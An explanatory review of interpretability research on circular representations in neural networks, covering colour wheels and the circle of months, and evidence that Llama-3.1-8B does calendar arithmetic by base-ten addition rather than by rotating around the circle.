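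The notebook also describes a causal test called a "neural joystick". UKP Lab fitted a linear decoder that converts activations to RGB, moved the activation for blue 85% of the way towards the activation for red, and decoded the result. The hue changed from 240 degrees to 349.4, close to red. But the decoder had more than 2,000 dimensions with which to fit at most 360 images, and it reproduced the training colours almost exactly. Since it is linear, its output for the moved activation had to be

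0.15 × (0, 0, 1) + 0.85 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.85, 0, 0.15),

which has a hue of 349.4 degrees. The plain and textured images gave exactly the same answer, as would random activations with an equally exact decoder. The calculation never returns the altered activation to Qwen2.5-VL, so it can't show whether the model uses the ring. For that, a researcher would have to put the altered activation back into the model and see whether it then describes a blue patch as red.

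## Colour and calendar circles in models trained only on text

A language model trained only on text receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary index and looks up a list of numbers for that index. Those numbers are random when training begins, and nothing about the indices for "red", "orange" and "green" indicates that orange is closer to red than green is. If the activations for colour words form a ring, the model learned that order from how people use the words. This removes the main doubt about the experiments with patches and photographs, where the ring could be a copy of the RGB input. The same doubt still applies to many experiments on language models, however, because they describe colours in a code that contains their RGB values.

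### Early evidence that text contains colour similarity

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, located 18 common English colour words in the CIELAB colour space by averaging the colour chips that people had called by each name. They compared the similarities between these locations with the similarities between the words' activations in three language models. The agreement was modest but statistically significant. With the words in ordinary sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.26 and 0.25. Much of this agreement didn't require a large network, since fastText, a much simpler model that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 0.23, and statistics on which words occur within three words of each colour term reached 0.17.

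The agreement also depends on the kind of colour name. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, used nearly a million names that website visitors had invented. The models' representations of the names aligned poorly with the colours, and the alignment fell further as the names became more subjective. Yet the models were surprisingly good at filling in the missing comparative between two names, such as "darker" in "rotten meat red is darker than ripe red pepper".

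In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli, instead of examining the models' activations. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for 14 colours and 0.92 for 25 musical tones. A map of the colour ratings showed the colour wheel. GPT-3's ratings of the tones gave a spiral, with notes an octave apart on neighbouring turns. The spiral is regular partly because the researchers first averaged the ratings over all pairs of tones separated by the same interval. But averaging can't explain the turns, which come from a jump in similarity at exactly 12 semitones, the octave.

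GPT-4 had also trained on images, so it is an imperfect test of what a model can learn from text. Marjieh and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4's lead over the older models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16), where pictures shouldn't help. This is a reasonable but indirect argument that images don't explain its lead on colour.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) made a stricter comparison in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*. They compared ratings of 93 colours from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. They matched the colours between sources using only the ratings, with no information about which colour was which. The table shows how well each source matched the people with typical vision.

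| Source of distances | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Guessing would match one in 93 colours, or 1.08%, and GPT-4 matched the colour-blind group at exactly that rate. One would expect this if GPT-4 learned about colour from material by people with typical vision.

However, the matching rate exaggerates the differences between the sources. CIELAB distances correlate more strongly with human judgements than GPT-3.5's ratings do, but have a lower matching rate. A set of distances can be broadly right and still contain errors that lead the matching method to the wrong arrangement. Still, the table shows that GPT-4's ratings aren't simply RGB or CIELAB distances.

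### What a hex code gives away

That comparison matters because Marjieh and colleagues and Kawakita and colleagues both described the colours with hex codes, which web designers use to write the three RGB numbers in base 16. In #9B081A, the pair 9B stands for 155, 08 for 8 and 1A for 26, each out of 255. Red is at 61% of its maximum, green at 3% and blue at 10%, which makes a dark red.

Language models can do this conversion. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) lists some of the phrases that models produced when asked to describe #9B081A, including "dark red", "maroon" and "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue". Like z0u's autoencoder, a model that receives hex codes has the loop of saturated hues in its input, but it has to decode the notation.

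A model could get a colour wheel from hex codes in two ways. It might do arithmetic on the three numbers in each code, or it might go from the code to a name such as "maroon" and use what it has learned about that name. The RGB row in the table suggests that arithmetic alone isn't enough for GPT-4. Kawakita and colleagues didn't have access to GPT-4's activations, so their result is about its answers, not its internal representation.

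### Where in the network the ring appears

Singh and Chopra examined activations in four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They gave each model a short prompt ending in a hex code and recorded the activation at the last token (tokens are the pieces into which a model divides its input). At every layer, they mapped the colours and compared the distances between them with human similarity judgements.

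In Llama-3-8B, the colours formed only fragments of a pattern in the early layers and a clear ring at the layer with the best alignment. The ring then deteriorated towards the output. In the two Llama models and Gemma-7B, alignment rose and fell once, peaking in the early-to-middle layers. In Qwen-3-4B, it had a second, smaller rise before the final decline. Singh and Chopra concluded that perceptual geometry is transient, although the arrangement of emotions stayed comparatively stable in the later layers.

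The rise may occur simply because the model's layers must bring the red and green values to the last token before a colour ring can form there. Before the first layer, the activation at that token contains only the last piece of the code, which may be little more than the amount of blue. Some rise was therefore inevitable, whether the ring came from perceptual knowledge or from the RGB values themselves. Comparing each layer with RGB distances would have helped to distinguish these two sources, but Singh and Chopra compared the layers only with human judgements.

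Experiments with colour words avoid the problem of hex codes. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested six models on thousands of descriptions, such as "dark green", that people had written in ten languages. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each description and compared the result with CIELAB. Alignment peaked between layers 0 and 6, then fell by about 80% by the last layer.

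Part of that fall depends on sample size. Loyola and colleagues repeated the analysis with random sets of 122 English descriptions, to match the number of colour chips in another of their tests. The table gives average scores over five such sets for the models trained only on text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Best score | Layer of best score | Score at last layer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
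| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 4.4 on average | 0.17 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 61% |

The decline is still there, but it is smaller. More surprisingly, although Loyola and colleagues describe a peak in early-to-intermediate layers, three of these five models matched perception best at layer 0, the lookup table of word vectors, before any processing. The models are therefore unlikely to build up a perceptual colour space as they process a description. They more likely start with whatever colour structure the word vectors have, and lose some of it as they turn to predicting the next word.

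Even the peak score may be weak evidence about perception. At layer 0, the averaged activation for "dark green" is the average of the vectors for its pieces. "Dark green" and "light green" would therefore be close together even if every word had a random vector, because they share a word. They are also fairly close in CIELAB, so the shared word would raise the score even though random vectors contain no information about how green relates to blue or yellow.

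Shared words could also explain another of the study's main findings. Descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", had peak scores about four times as high as those that did not, such as "dull teal" (0.36 and 0.09 in Llama). Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic terms evoke perceptual structure. But the 2,916 English descriptions with a basic term use only eleven such terms, so many must share one. Using a single description for each colour word would show how much alignment remains without shared words. Abdou and colleagues did roughly this with their 18 words and found a weak but real correlation.

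Loyola and colleagues also measured whether colour descriptions in different languages have the same geometry. Depending on the model, agreement between pairs of languages averaged 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that models learn a colour geometry that is partly universal across languages but not grounded in perception. The low CIELAB scores support this distinction, but shared words may again inflate the agreement at layer 0, since descriptions of greens share the word "green" in English and "vert" in French.

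They also argue that perceptual alignment predicts how well a simple classifier can perform colour tasks from a layer's activations. The correlation they highlight is 0.70, for one model on one task. Of the 120 correlations they calculated, 12.5% were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the link is probably real but weak.

### A ring from colour names alone

The clearest ring from words appears in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025). The researchers used an OpenAI model that converts a piece of text into 3,072 numbers. Each input sentence gave an object's colour, using a colour name from a large online survey, and then asked what colour the object was. The sentences contained no hex codes, which the researchers used only to select the names and colour the plotted dots.

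In the first three principal components, the colour names roughly formed a bent loop from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The input contained no RGB values or wavelengths, so the order must have come from language.

The closed shape is partly due to the choice of colour names. Modell and colleagues removed colours with low saturation, very bright colours, names that didn't obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers. This excluded the greys and pastels, leaving mostly the rim of colour space. But the selection can't explain why the hues are in the right order around the rim.

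Compound colour names in English are one simple source for that order. People use names such as "bluish green" and "reddish orange" for hues that lie between two others, but they rarely say "reddish green". The common compounds link each hue to its neighbours and together form a ring. A model that places each compound near both of its parts would therefore come close to reproducing a colour wheel.

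The spacing of the colours around the loop is less convincing than their order. Modell and colleagues compared distances along the loop with distances around an evenly spaced circle. In the same test on the 365 dates of the year, the two sets of distances correlated at 0.97, but they call the match for colours only "weakly plausible". The calendar circle is thus more regular than the colour circle, which is one reason to begin the explanation with months.

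### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from counts of how often words occur near each other. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, and then check whether the same circle appears in larger models.

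They counted how often each pair of words in a 25,000-word vocabulary appeared within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. If P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities, then the normalised co-occurrence is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

This is zero for two words that occur together as often as chance predicts. For a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts, it is 1/1.5, or 0.67. These values are close to the pointwise mutual information that Huh and colleagues use in their derivation, which is log 2, or 0.69, for the same pair.

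Word2vec never sees this table, but some of the same researchers had already shown that its training approximately finds vectors whose inner products reproduce it. This determines the vectors, apart from rotations. If φₖ is the k-th eigenvector of M and λₖ its eigenvalue, then

coordinate k of word i = φₖ(i) × √|λₖ|.

The shape of a group of words therefore follows from the eigenvectors of a table of counts.

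In that table, the value for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January occurs with February about as often, relative to chance, as June does with July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount doesn't change the value. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is then a shifted copy of the one above. The same pattern, called circulant, makes a PCA plot of smoothly varying hues round, because its eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

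This is easy to check with numbers. Let the similarity of two months be exp(−d/3), where d is the number of months between them, counted the shorter way round the year. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve of this kind fits the Wikipedia counts well, though the 3 is only for illustration.

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

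Now give each month the value of a cosine that completes one cycle a year: 1 for January, 0.87 for February and December, 0.5 for March and November, 0 for April and October, and so on down to −1 for July. To multiply by the January row of the table, we weight these values by their similarity to January and add them up:

1 + 2(0.72 × 0.87) + 2(0.51 × 0.5) + 0 − 2(0.26 × 0.5) − 2(0.19 × 0.87) − 0.14 ≈ 2.03

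January starts with 1 and ends with 2.03. The sum for every other month is also 2.03 times its starting value. April's sum is zero because the months before it cancel the months after it. The cosine is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.03, and so is the matching sine, the same wave shifted by three months. The other eigenvectors are faster waves.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of components | Share of variance after centring |
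|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 1 | 2% |

There is also a constant eigenvector, with eigenvalue 5.24, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The first two components are therefore the slow cosine and sine. If we number the months from m = 0 for January, month m is at

0.58 × (cos 30°m, sin 30°m).

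The months lie in calendar order on a perfect circle of radius 0.58. The only circular feature built into the calculation was that December is next to January. A table of similarities is enough to produce a circle if similarity depends only on distance around a cycle and falls smoothly with that distance.

The two-dimensional plot leaves out 40% of the variance. On the next component, the months' values rise and fall twice over the year, so adding it as a third dimension bends the ring into a saddle. Modell and colleagues noticed this bend in the language model Mistral 7B, where earlier work had shown circles of months and weekdays in two dimensions. The theory explains the bend as the next wave in the series.

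### How well the theory fits real models

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle in vectors trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. The main exception was May, whose Wikipedia vector was out of place because "may" is also a verb. The researchers therefore left it out when they calculated the components. In Gemma, May was also out of place when it appeared alone, but when the prompt made clear that it was a month, its vector moved towards the circle across the layers. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of fixed word vectors can't explain this correction.

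Sequences that do not close, such as years, should give an open, rippled curve. The Wikipedia vectors for years follow this curve, with kinks at the two world wars, whose events set those years apart from others. Modell and colleagues found a larger departure in GPT-2, where recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Distances along the curve matched the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, with a correlation of 0.99. Similarity in that model therefore doesn't depend only on the interval between two years, so translation symmetry, which is a good approximation for months, is a rougher one for years.

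The match with Gemma doesn't prove that Gemma's circle came from counts of neighbouring words. Any process that places the months smoothly around a closed loop, with nearer months more alike, will produce the same sines and cosines. A model might have learned the loop from explicit statements such as "February follows January". Researchers have to change the training text to find out which parts of it matter.

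### Taking the months out of each other's company

Karkada and colleagues asked what would happen if no two months ever appeared near each other. They edited the table of counts, although they describe the change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. For every pair of months, they replaced the observed probability with the value expected by chance, P(i)P(j). This set all 144 month-by-month entries of M to zero and left the other 625 million or so entries unchanged. They then calculated new vectors with 1,000 dimensions.

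The months still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products of the new vectors were close to the month-by-month values that the researchers had deleted, so the rest of the table must also contain information about which months are neighbours.

Karkada and colleagues traced the circle of months to seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. January and February have similar representations because they occur with the same words, even if they never occur together. To test this, the researchers used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the co-occurrence entries between months set to zero, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

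This second test is less convincing than the first because the researchers used the order of the calendar to choose the words. They looked for words whose association with the months rises and falls once a year, so the chosen words were likely to reproduce that order. The test with the whole vocabulary doesn't have this weakness, since nobody chose the words.

The mathematical explanation treats the time of year as a latent variable, something that never appears in the table but affects many of its entries. Here is a simplified version. Write the time of year t as an angle, and suppose that word i is most common at time tᵢ:

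P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + a cos(t − tᵢ)]

With a = 0.6, the word is 60% more common than average at its peak and 60% less common half a year later. If season is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × [1 + (a²/2) cos(tᵢ − tⱼ)].

Two words that peak at the same time of year then co-occur 18% more often than chance, and two words that peak in opposite seasons co-occur 18% less often. This deviation from chance depends only on how far apart in the year the words peak, so the translation symmetry follows from their shared dependence on the time of year and doesn't have to be assumed.

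The model also explains why the circle is so hard to destroy: any particular set of entries matters less as more words follow the seasons. Suppose 1,000 words are seasonal in this way, with peaks spread evenly over the year. The two leading eigenvalues are then about 0.18 × 1,000/2, or 90. Deleting the entries for twelve months can change them by at most 0.18 × 12/2, or about 1. The months move roughly 1% closer to the centre of the circle and stay in order.

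The vectors must also have too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table exactly. The model could do so with 25,000 dimensions, even for the deleted entries, but with 1,000 it keeps the patterns that many words share, including the seasons.

Karkada and colleagues edited a table and recalculated word vectors, but they did not retrain a language model. Training even a small one on text without sentences that mention two months would be informative. This would be a harsher test than editing the table, because deleting the sentences would also remove some of the evidence linking months to seasonal words.

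### Does the explanation extend to colour?

Karkada and colleagues say their theory should also apply to the colour wheel, which is another closed sequence, but their experiments cover only time and geography, so the explanation is still an extrapolation for colour.

Colour words are likely to fit a circle less well than month names because they are less interchangeable. Apart from May, month names are used in nearly the same way, but "orange" is also a fruit, "green" is a political movement, and "blue" can mean sad. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words that tend to occur in fixed phrases match CIELAB less well. These differences in usage break the symmetry on which the circle depends, and may be why the colour loop that Modell and colleagues found fits an even circle only weakly.

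It is also less clear what links neighbouring colours in the way that seasons link neighbouring months. The link may be the colours of things. Words such as "blood", "rust", "leaf" and "sky" each favour a range of hues, so they could connect neighbouring colour words that never occur together. As with months, the test would be to set all the colour-by-colour entries to chance, recalculate the vectors and see whether the ring remains. If it did, the colours of objects would be a likely source of the order. If not, the order would more likely come from phrases that put colour words side by side, including compounds such as "blue-green".

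### A fact about the world or a fact about the data?

One possible lesson from this explanation is optimistic about interpretability. The calendar circle has a cause outside the text. The Earth goes round the Sun, so skiing, harvests and hurricanes have their seasons, and this affects how thousands of words are used. With so many traces in the text, a model is likely to learn the pattern even if much of the evidence is removed. We should therefore expect to find the circle in models of different designs, and so far researchers have. The natural abstraction and Platonic representation hypotheses would predict roughly this result, which gives some reason to hope that people will recognise what networks contain.

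Finding the same circles in many models is weaker evidence about the world than it looks, because the models learn from much the same text, so their results are not independent.

The circle can appear without a neural network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million Wikipedia passages. They then applied PCA directly to the twelve columns for the months, and the months formed a circle. A sceptic could argue that finding the circle inside a language model therefore shows only that the model absorbed a regularity in its data, which was never in much doubt. Whether and how the model uses the regularity would remain unknown.

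Prieto and colleagues' next experiment supports the sceptic. They trained autoencoders to compress the 10,000 word indicators into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. With a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers, the circle of months appeared in the learned weights. This arrangement is useful because related words can help to reconstruct each other. If "December" is present, for example, "Christmas" becomes more likely. But as they widened the bottleneck, the months moved apart until they were nearly at right angles, and the circle disappeared. The Roman numerals from I to X kept their ordered arrangement at a width where the circle of months had already disappeared.

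A wider autoencoder has room to store each month separately, so it no longer needs to use one word to predict another. In a small version with twelve artificial features, reconstruction became almost perfect just as the circle vanished. In this kind of network, then, the circle is a sign of compression, and its absence doesn't mean the network has learned less about months.

Both lessons may be right, because the optimist's is about whether people will recognise what they find in networks, and the sceptic's is about whether recognising it explains the network's behaviour. The theory strengthens the case for recognition, but it also means we should expect a circle of months in a language model whether or not any later layer uses it. Finding the circle is therefore little evidence that the model computes with it.

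Some circles exist because a network computes with them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a clock face, using data in which every pair of numbers occurred together equally often. Co-occurrence therefore couldn't have produced the circle that appeared. It formed because sines and cosines are useful for this kind of addition. The network still got 94% of its answers right when the researchers kept only the directions that encode the sines and cosines, but its accuracy fell to 3% when they removed just those directions.

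A circle that a network learned for doing arithmetic looks the same on a PCA plot as one that it learned from word counts. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape follows the correlations in the data. This check doesn't show which kind of circle a language model has for the months, because the correlations are there and the circle would also be useful for working out what month comes five months after November. A model could also learn the circle from word counts and then use it for arithmetic, or have the circle but do the arithmetic another way, as Llama does when it adds months in base ten.

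## A language model that has a circle of months but adds in base ten

If a language model stores the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart, the obvious way for it to work out six months after August is to rotate around the circle. August, the eighth month, is at 240 degrees, and six months is half a turn, or 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and February is at 60 degrees. The end of the year needs no special treatment, because rotating past December leads back to January.

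Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, represents the months in a circle and often correctly answers questions such as which month is six months after August. It seems to add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February, rather than rotate around the circle. Rotation was a reasonable guess, because some small networks do add that way.

### Small networks that add by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 is 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and saw 30% of the possible pairs, which it memorised first. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have learned a general method.

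The researchers worked out the method from the network's weights. The network converts each number a to the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places the numbers on a circle. It then combines two numbers with the usual formulas for adding angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The network scores each possible answer c as cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on the others.

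When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. So this network uses the circles to do the addition. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced networks with different mechanisms, even for this simple task.

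### Changing the month on the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for similar circles in language models. They grouped the directions in sparse autoencoder dictionaries by similarity and plotted the activations that each group reconstructs. Days and months formed circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Such circles were rare. The researchers inspected about 2,000 groups from Mistral and found no other clear examples.

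They then gave models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 month questions right, and Mistral got 125. GPT-2 has a circle of months but got only 10 right, slightly fewer than the 12 expected from guessing, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the more capable models use their circles by changing the activation at the word for the starting month or day. They moved it to another month's or day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt with that other month or day. When they tried many positions on and around Mistral's circle of weekdays, the angle largely determined the answer.

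This is good evidence that the models read the starting month or day from the circle, but it doesn't show much about what they do next. A model that rotates would pass the test, but so would one that converts August's position to the number 8 and adds 6. Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might use a trigonometric method like the one in small networks, but they did not test this. Their support for it was a circle of answers in Mistral's later layers, which became visible only after they subtracted what the starting day and the interval could each explain separately.

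### Where the month meets the interval

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the guess directly in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and gave it plain sums such as "6+8=". For intervals of up to one full cycle, it got 82% of the month questions right, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. With intervals of up to two cycles, the figures fell to 65%, 71% and 71%.

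Llama's errors were the first evidence, though weak, that it doesn't add months by rotating around the circle. With January as 1, the answer falls in the same year when the month and the interval add up to 12 or less. Llama got all 66 of those questions right, but only about two thirds of the 78 questions with intervals of up to a year that run into the next one. A model that rotates should do equally well on both kinds. However, questions that cross the new year also tend to have longer intervals, and the slightly older Llama 3 8B made only one mistake on the same 144 combinations when Engels and colleagues worded the question differently.

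Stronger evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt to another. For example, the two prompts might be "two months after April" and "six months after October". If part of the activation holds the starting month, copying only that part from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer December, which is two months after October.

Feucht and colleagues found such parts with a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix R, and replaces the first prompt's activation h with

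h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_c − h),

where h_c is the activation from the second prompt. Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the difference along the chosen directions, so everything else about the first prompt stays the same. The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts R until the swaps produce the expected answers. The share of new pairs for which a swap gives the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. For months, eight directions out of 4,096 were enough.

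The researchers searched separately for the starting month, the interval and the answer at every layer of the final token, where the model produces its answer. The results changed sharply at the MLP in layer 18, the block of neurons that processes each token separately. Just before this block, swapping the starting month worked 93% of the time and swapping the interval worked 98% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer now worked 85% of the time. The same change occurred for weekdays, hours and plain addition, though the two inputs to plain addition were harder to separate.

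A method that searches for successful swaps may find directions the model doesn't normally use, so a high score alone isn't conclusive. The change across the MLP is more convincing, because the same search could isolate the starting month just before the MLP but mostly failed just after it, as one would expect if the MLP had combined the month with the interval.

Feucht and colleagues also used probes to look for the calendar circles. They found a circle at the word for the starting month throughout the layers, but they found no reliable circle of answers at the final token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. However, they searched only the five principal components with the most variance, so they could have missed a small circle. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could see the circle of answers only after they removed the traces of the inputs. The missing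 circle is therefore only suggestive evidence against rotation, and the case depends more on what happened when Feucht and colleagues moved activations between calendar questions and plain sums.

### Fourteen comes before February

Two months after January is March, and so is three months after December. The two calculations end at the same point on a circle of months, but ordinary addition gives 1 + 2 = 3 for the first and 12 + 3 = 15 for the second. If the model adds the numbers before converting the sum to a month, its activations after layer 18 should still differ between sums of 3 and 15.

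Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that holds the answer to a month question and put it into an unrelated addition problem. When they used "six months after August", the model tended to output 14. Questions with the same answer but different sums led to different numbers, such as 3 and 15 for March. Over 60% of these swaps produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model output a month.

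Swaps in the other direction, from plain addition into calendar questions, also worked. Putting the result of "6+8=" into any month question should give February. At layer 18, such swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of calendar question. Later layers can therefore convert a number from plain addition to a month, a day or an hour.

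Putting these results together, Llama seems to work out six months after August as follows:

1. At the word "August", the activation lies on the circle of months.
2. By about layer 15, the model has copied "six" to the final token, and by layer 18 it has copied August there too.
3. The MLP in layer 18 combines 8 and 6 into 14.
4. Later layers convert 14 to February, and a circle of answers becomes visible around layers 22 to 25.

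This also helps explain the model's wrong answers. Twenty months after October is month 10 + 20 = 30, which is June. Feucht and colleagues took the hidden result from month questions that the model had answered wrongly and moved it into addition prompts. The model then output the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to come after the addition, when it has to convert a number above 12 to a month, a step it wouldn't need if it were rotating around the year.

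### Circles for numbers

The addition itself involves circles of numbers rather than months. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that Llama-3.1-8B and two other models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle of period 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position that marks their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add by combining the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, much as the small networks do. The helix explained some other tasks, such as division, less well, so these models probably represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

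Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find number circles in plain sums, and found the same circles in calendar questions. The table shows the angle of three sums on several of these circles, and the last column shows where they would fall on a circle of months.

| Sum | Month | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Circle of months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | February | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° | 60° |
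| 12 | December | 0° | 144° | 72° | 216° | 0° |
| 14 | February | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 60° |

On a circle of months, 2 and 14 are the same point. Together, the number circles distinguish 2 from 14, but 2 and 12 coincide on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 and differ only on those with longer periods. The number circles may also explain why the swaps sometimes gave 114 instead of 14. All the periods that Feucht and colleagues found useful (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide 100, so adding 100 to a number leaves it in the same place on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because those questions never require it.

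Finding these patterns doesn't show that a model uses them, just as it didn't for the months. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe predicted a number's last digit well from the transformer's embeddings but no better than chance from the LSTM's. Fu and colleagues proved that a strong periodic pattern can exist even when no linear probe can use it, because other variation may obscure it.

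Feucht and colleagues therefore ran two tests of whether the model uses the number circles. In the first, they steered the model by changing its position on the circles. To steer towards 6, for example, they set the angle on each circle of period T to 360° × 6/T, which should make the model answer June to any question about months. On average this worked for months, weekdays and hours, even though the probes came from plain addition. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Results also varied between prompts, and steering largely failed for "three months after January". The circles clearly affect the answer, but at their normal size other information in the activation seems to matter too.

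Second, they looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write most strongly to the directions holding the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. All the neurons important for calendar questions were among the 28, except one used for hours. The table shows accuracy when the researchers switched off the 28 neurons and when they switched off all the others in the MLP. Calendar intervals are limited to one cycle.

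| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The same few neurons account for most of this MLP's effect on all four tasks. But accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Feucht and colleagues chose the cut-off for including a neuron by eye. They think it probably excluded some neurons with long periods, because the model made most of its extra errors on large sums.

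The 28 neurons fall into groups, each working with one period. Within a group, each neuron pushes the activation in one direction on the group's circle, and the pushes add up to an arrow that points to the sum. Llama's neurons suit this job because each one multiplies two quantities it reads from the activation, and the formulas for adding angles are made of such products. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting hour for one quantity and mainly the interval for the other.

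Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, the model gave more probability to the months on either side of the right answer. This suggests that the circle of period 2 helps separate neighbouring answers that the longer circles place close together.

### What the circle of months does

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they concern different places in the model. Engels and colleagues changed the representation of the starting month at the month's own token, in layers where the model hadn't yet copied it elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied the final token, where the model does the sum. One circle can represent August as the starting month, and another can represent February as the answer, without the model doing the addition in either circle.

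*Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) reports a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral and Qwen. Changing the starting month had the most effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at the final token had the most effect in the last third. This supports the distinction between input and output in all three models. It doesn't show that Mistral and Qwen also add in base ten, since a model that adds by rotation could show the same division.

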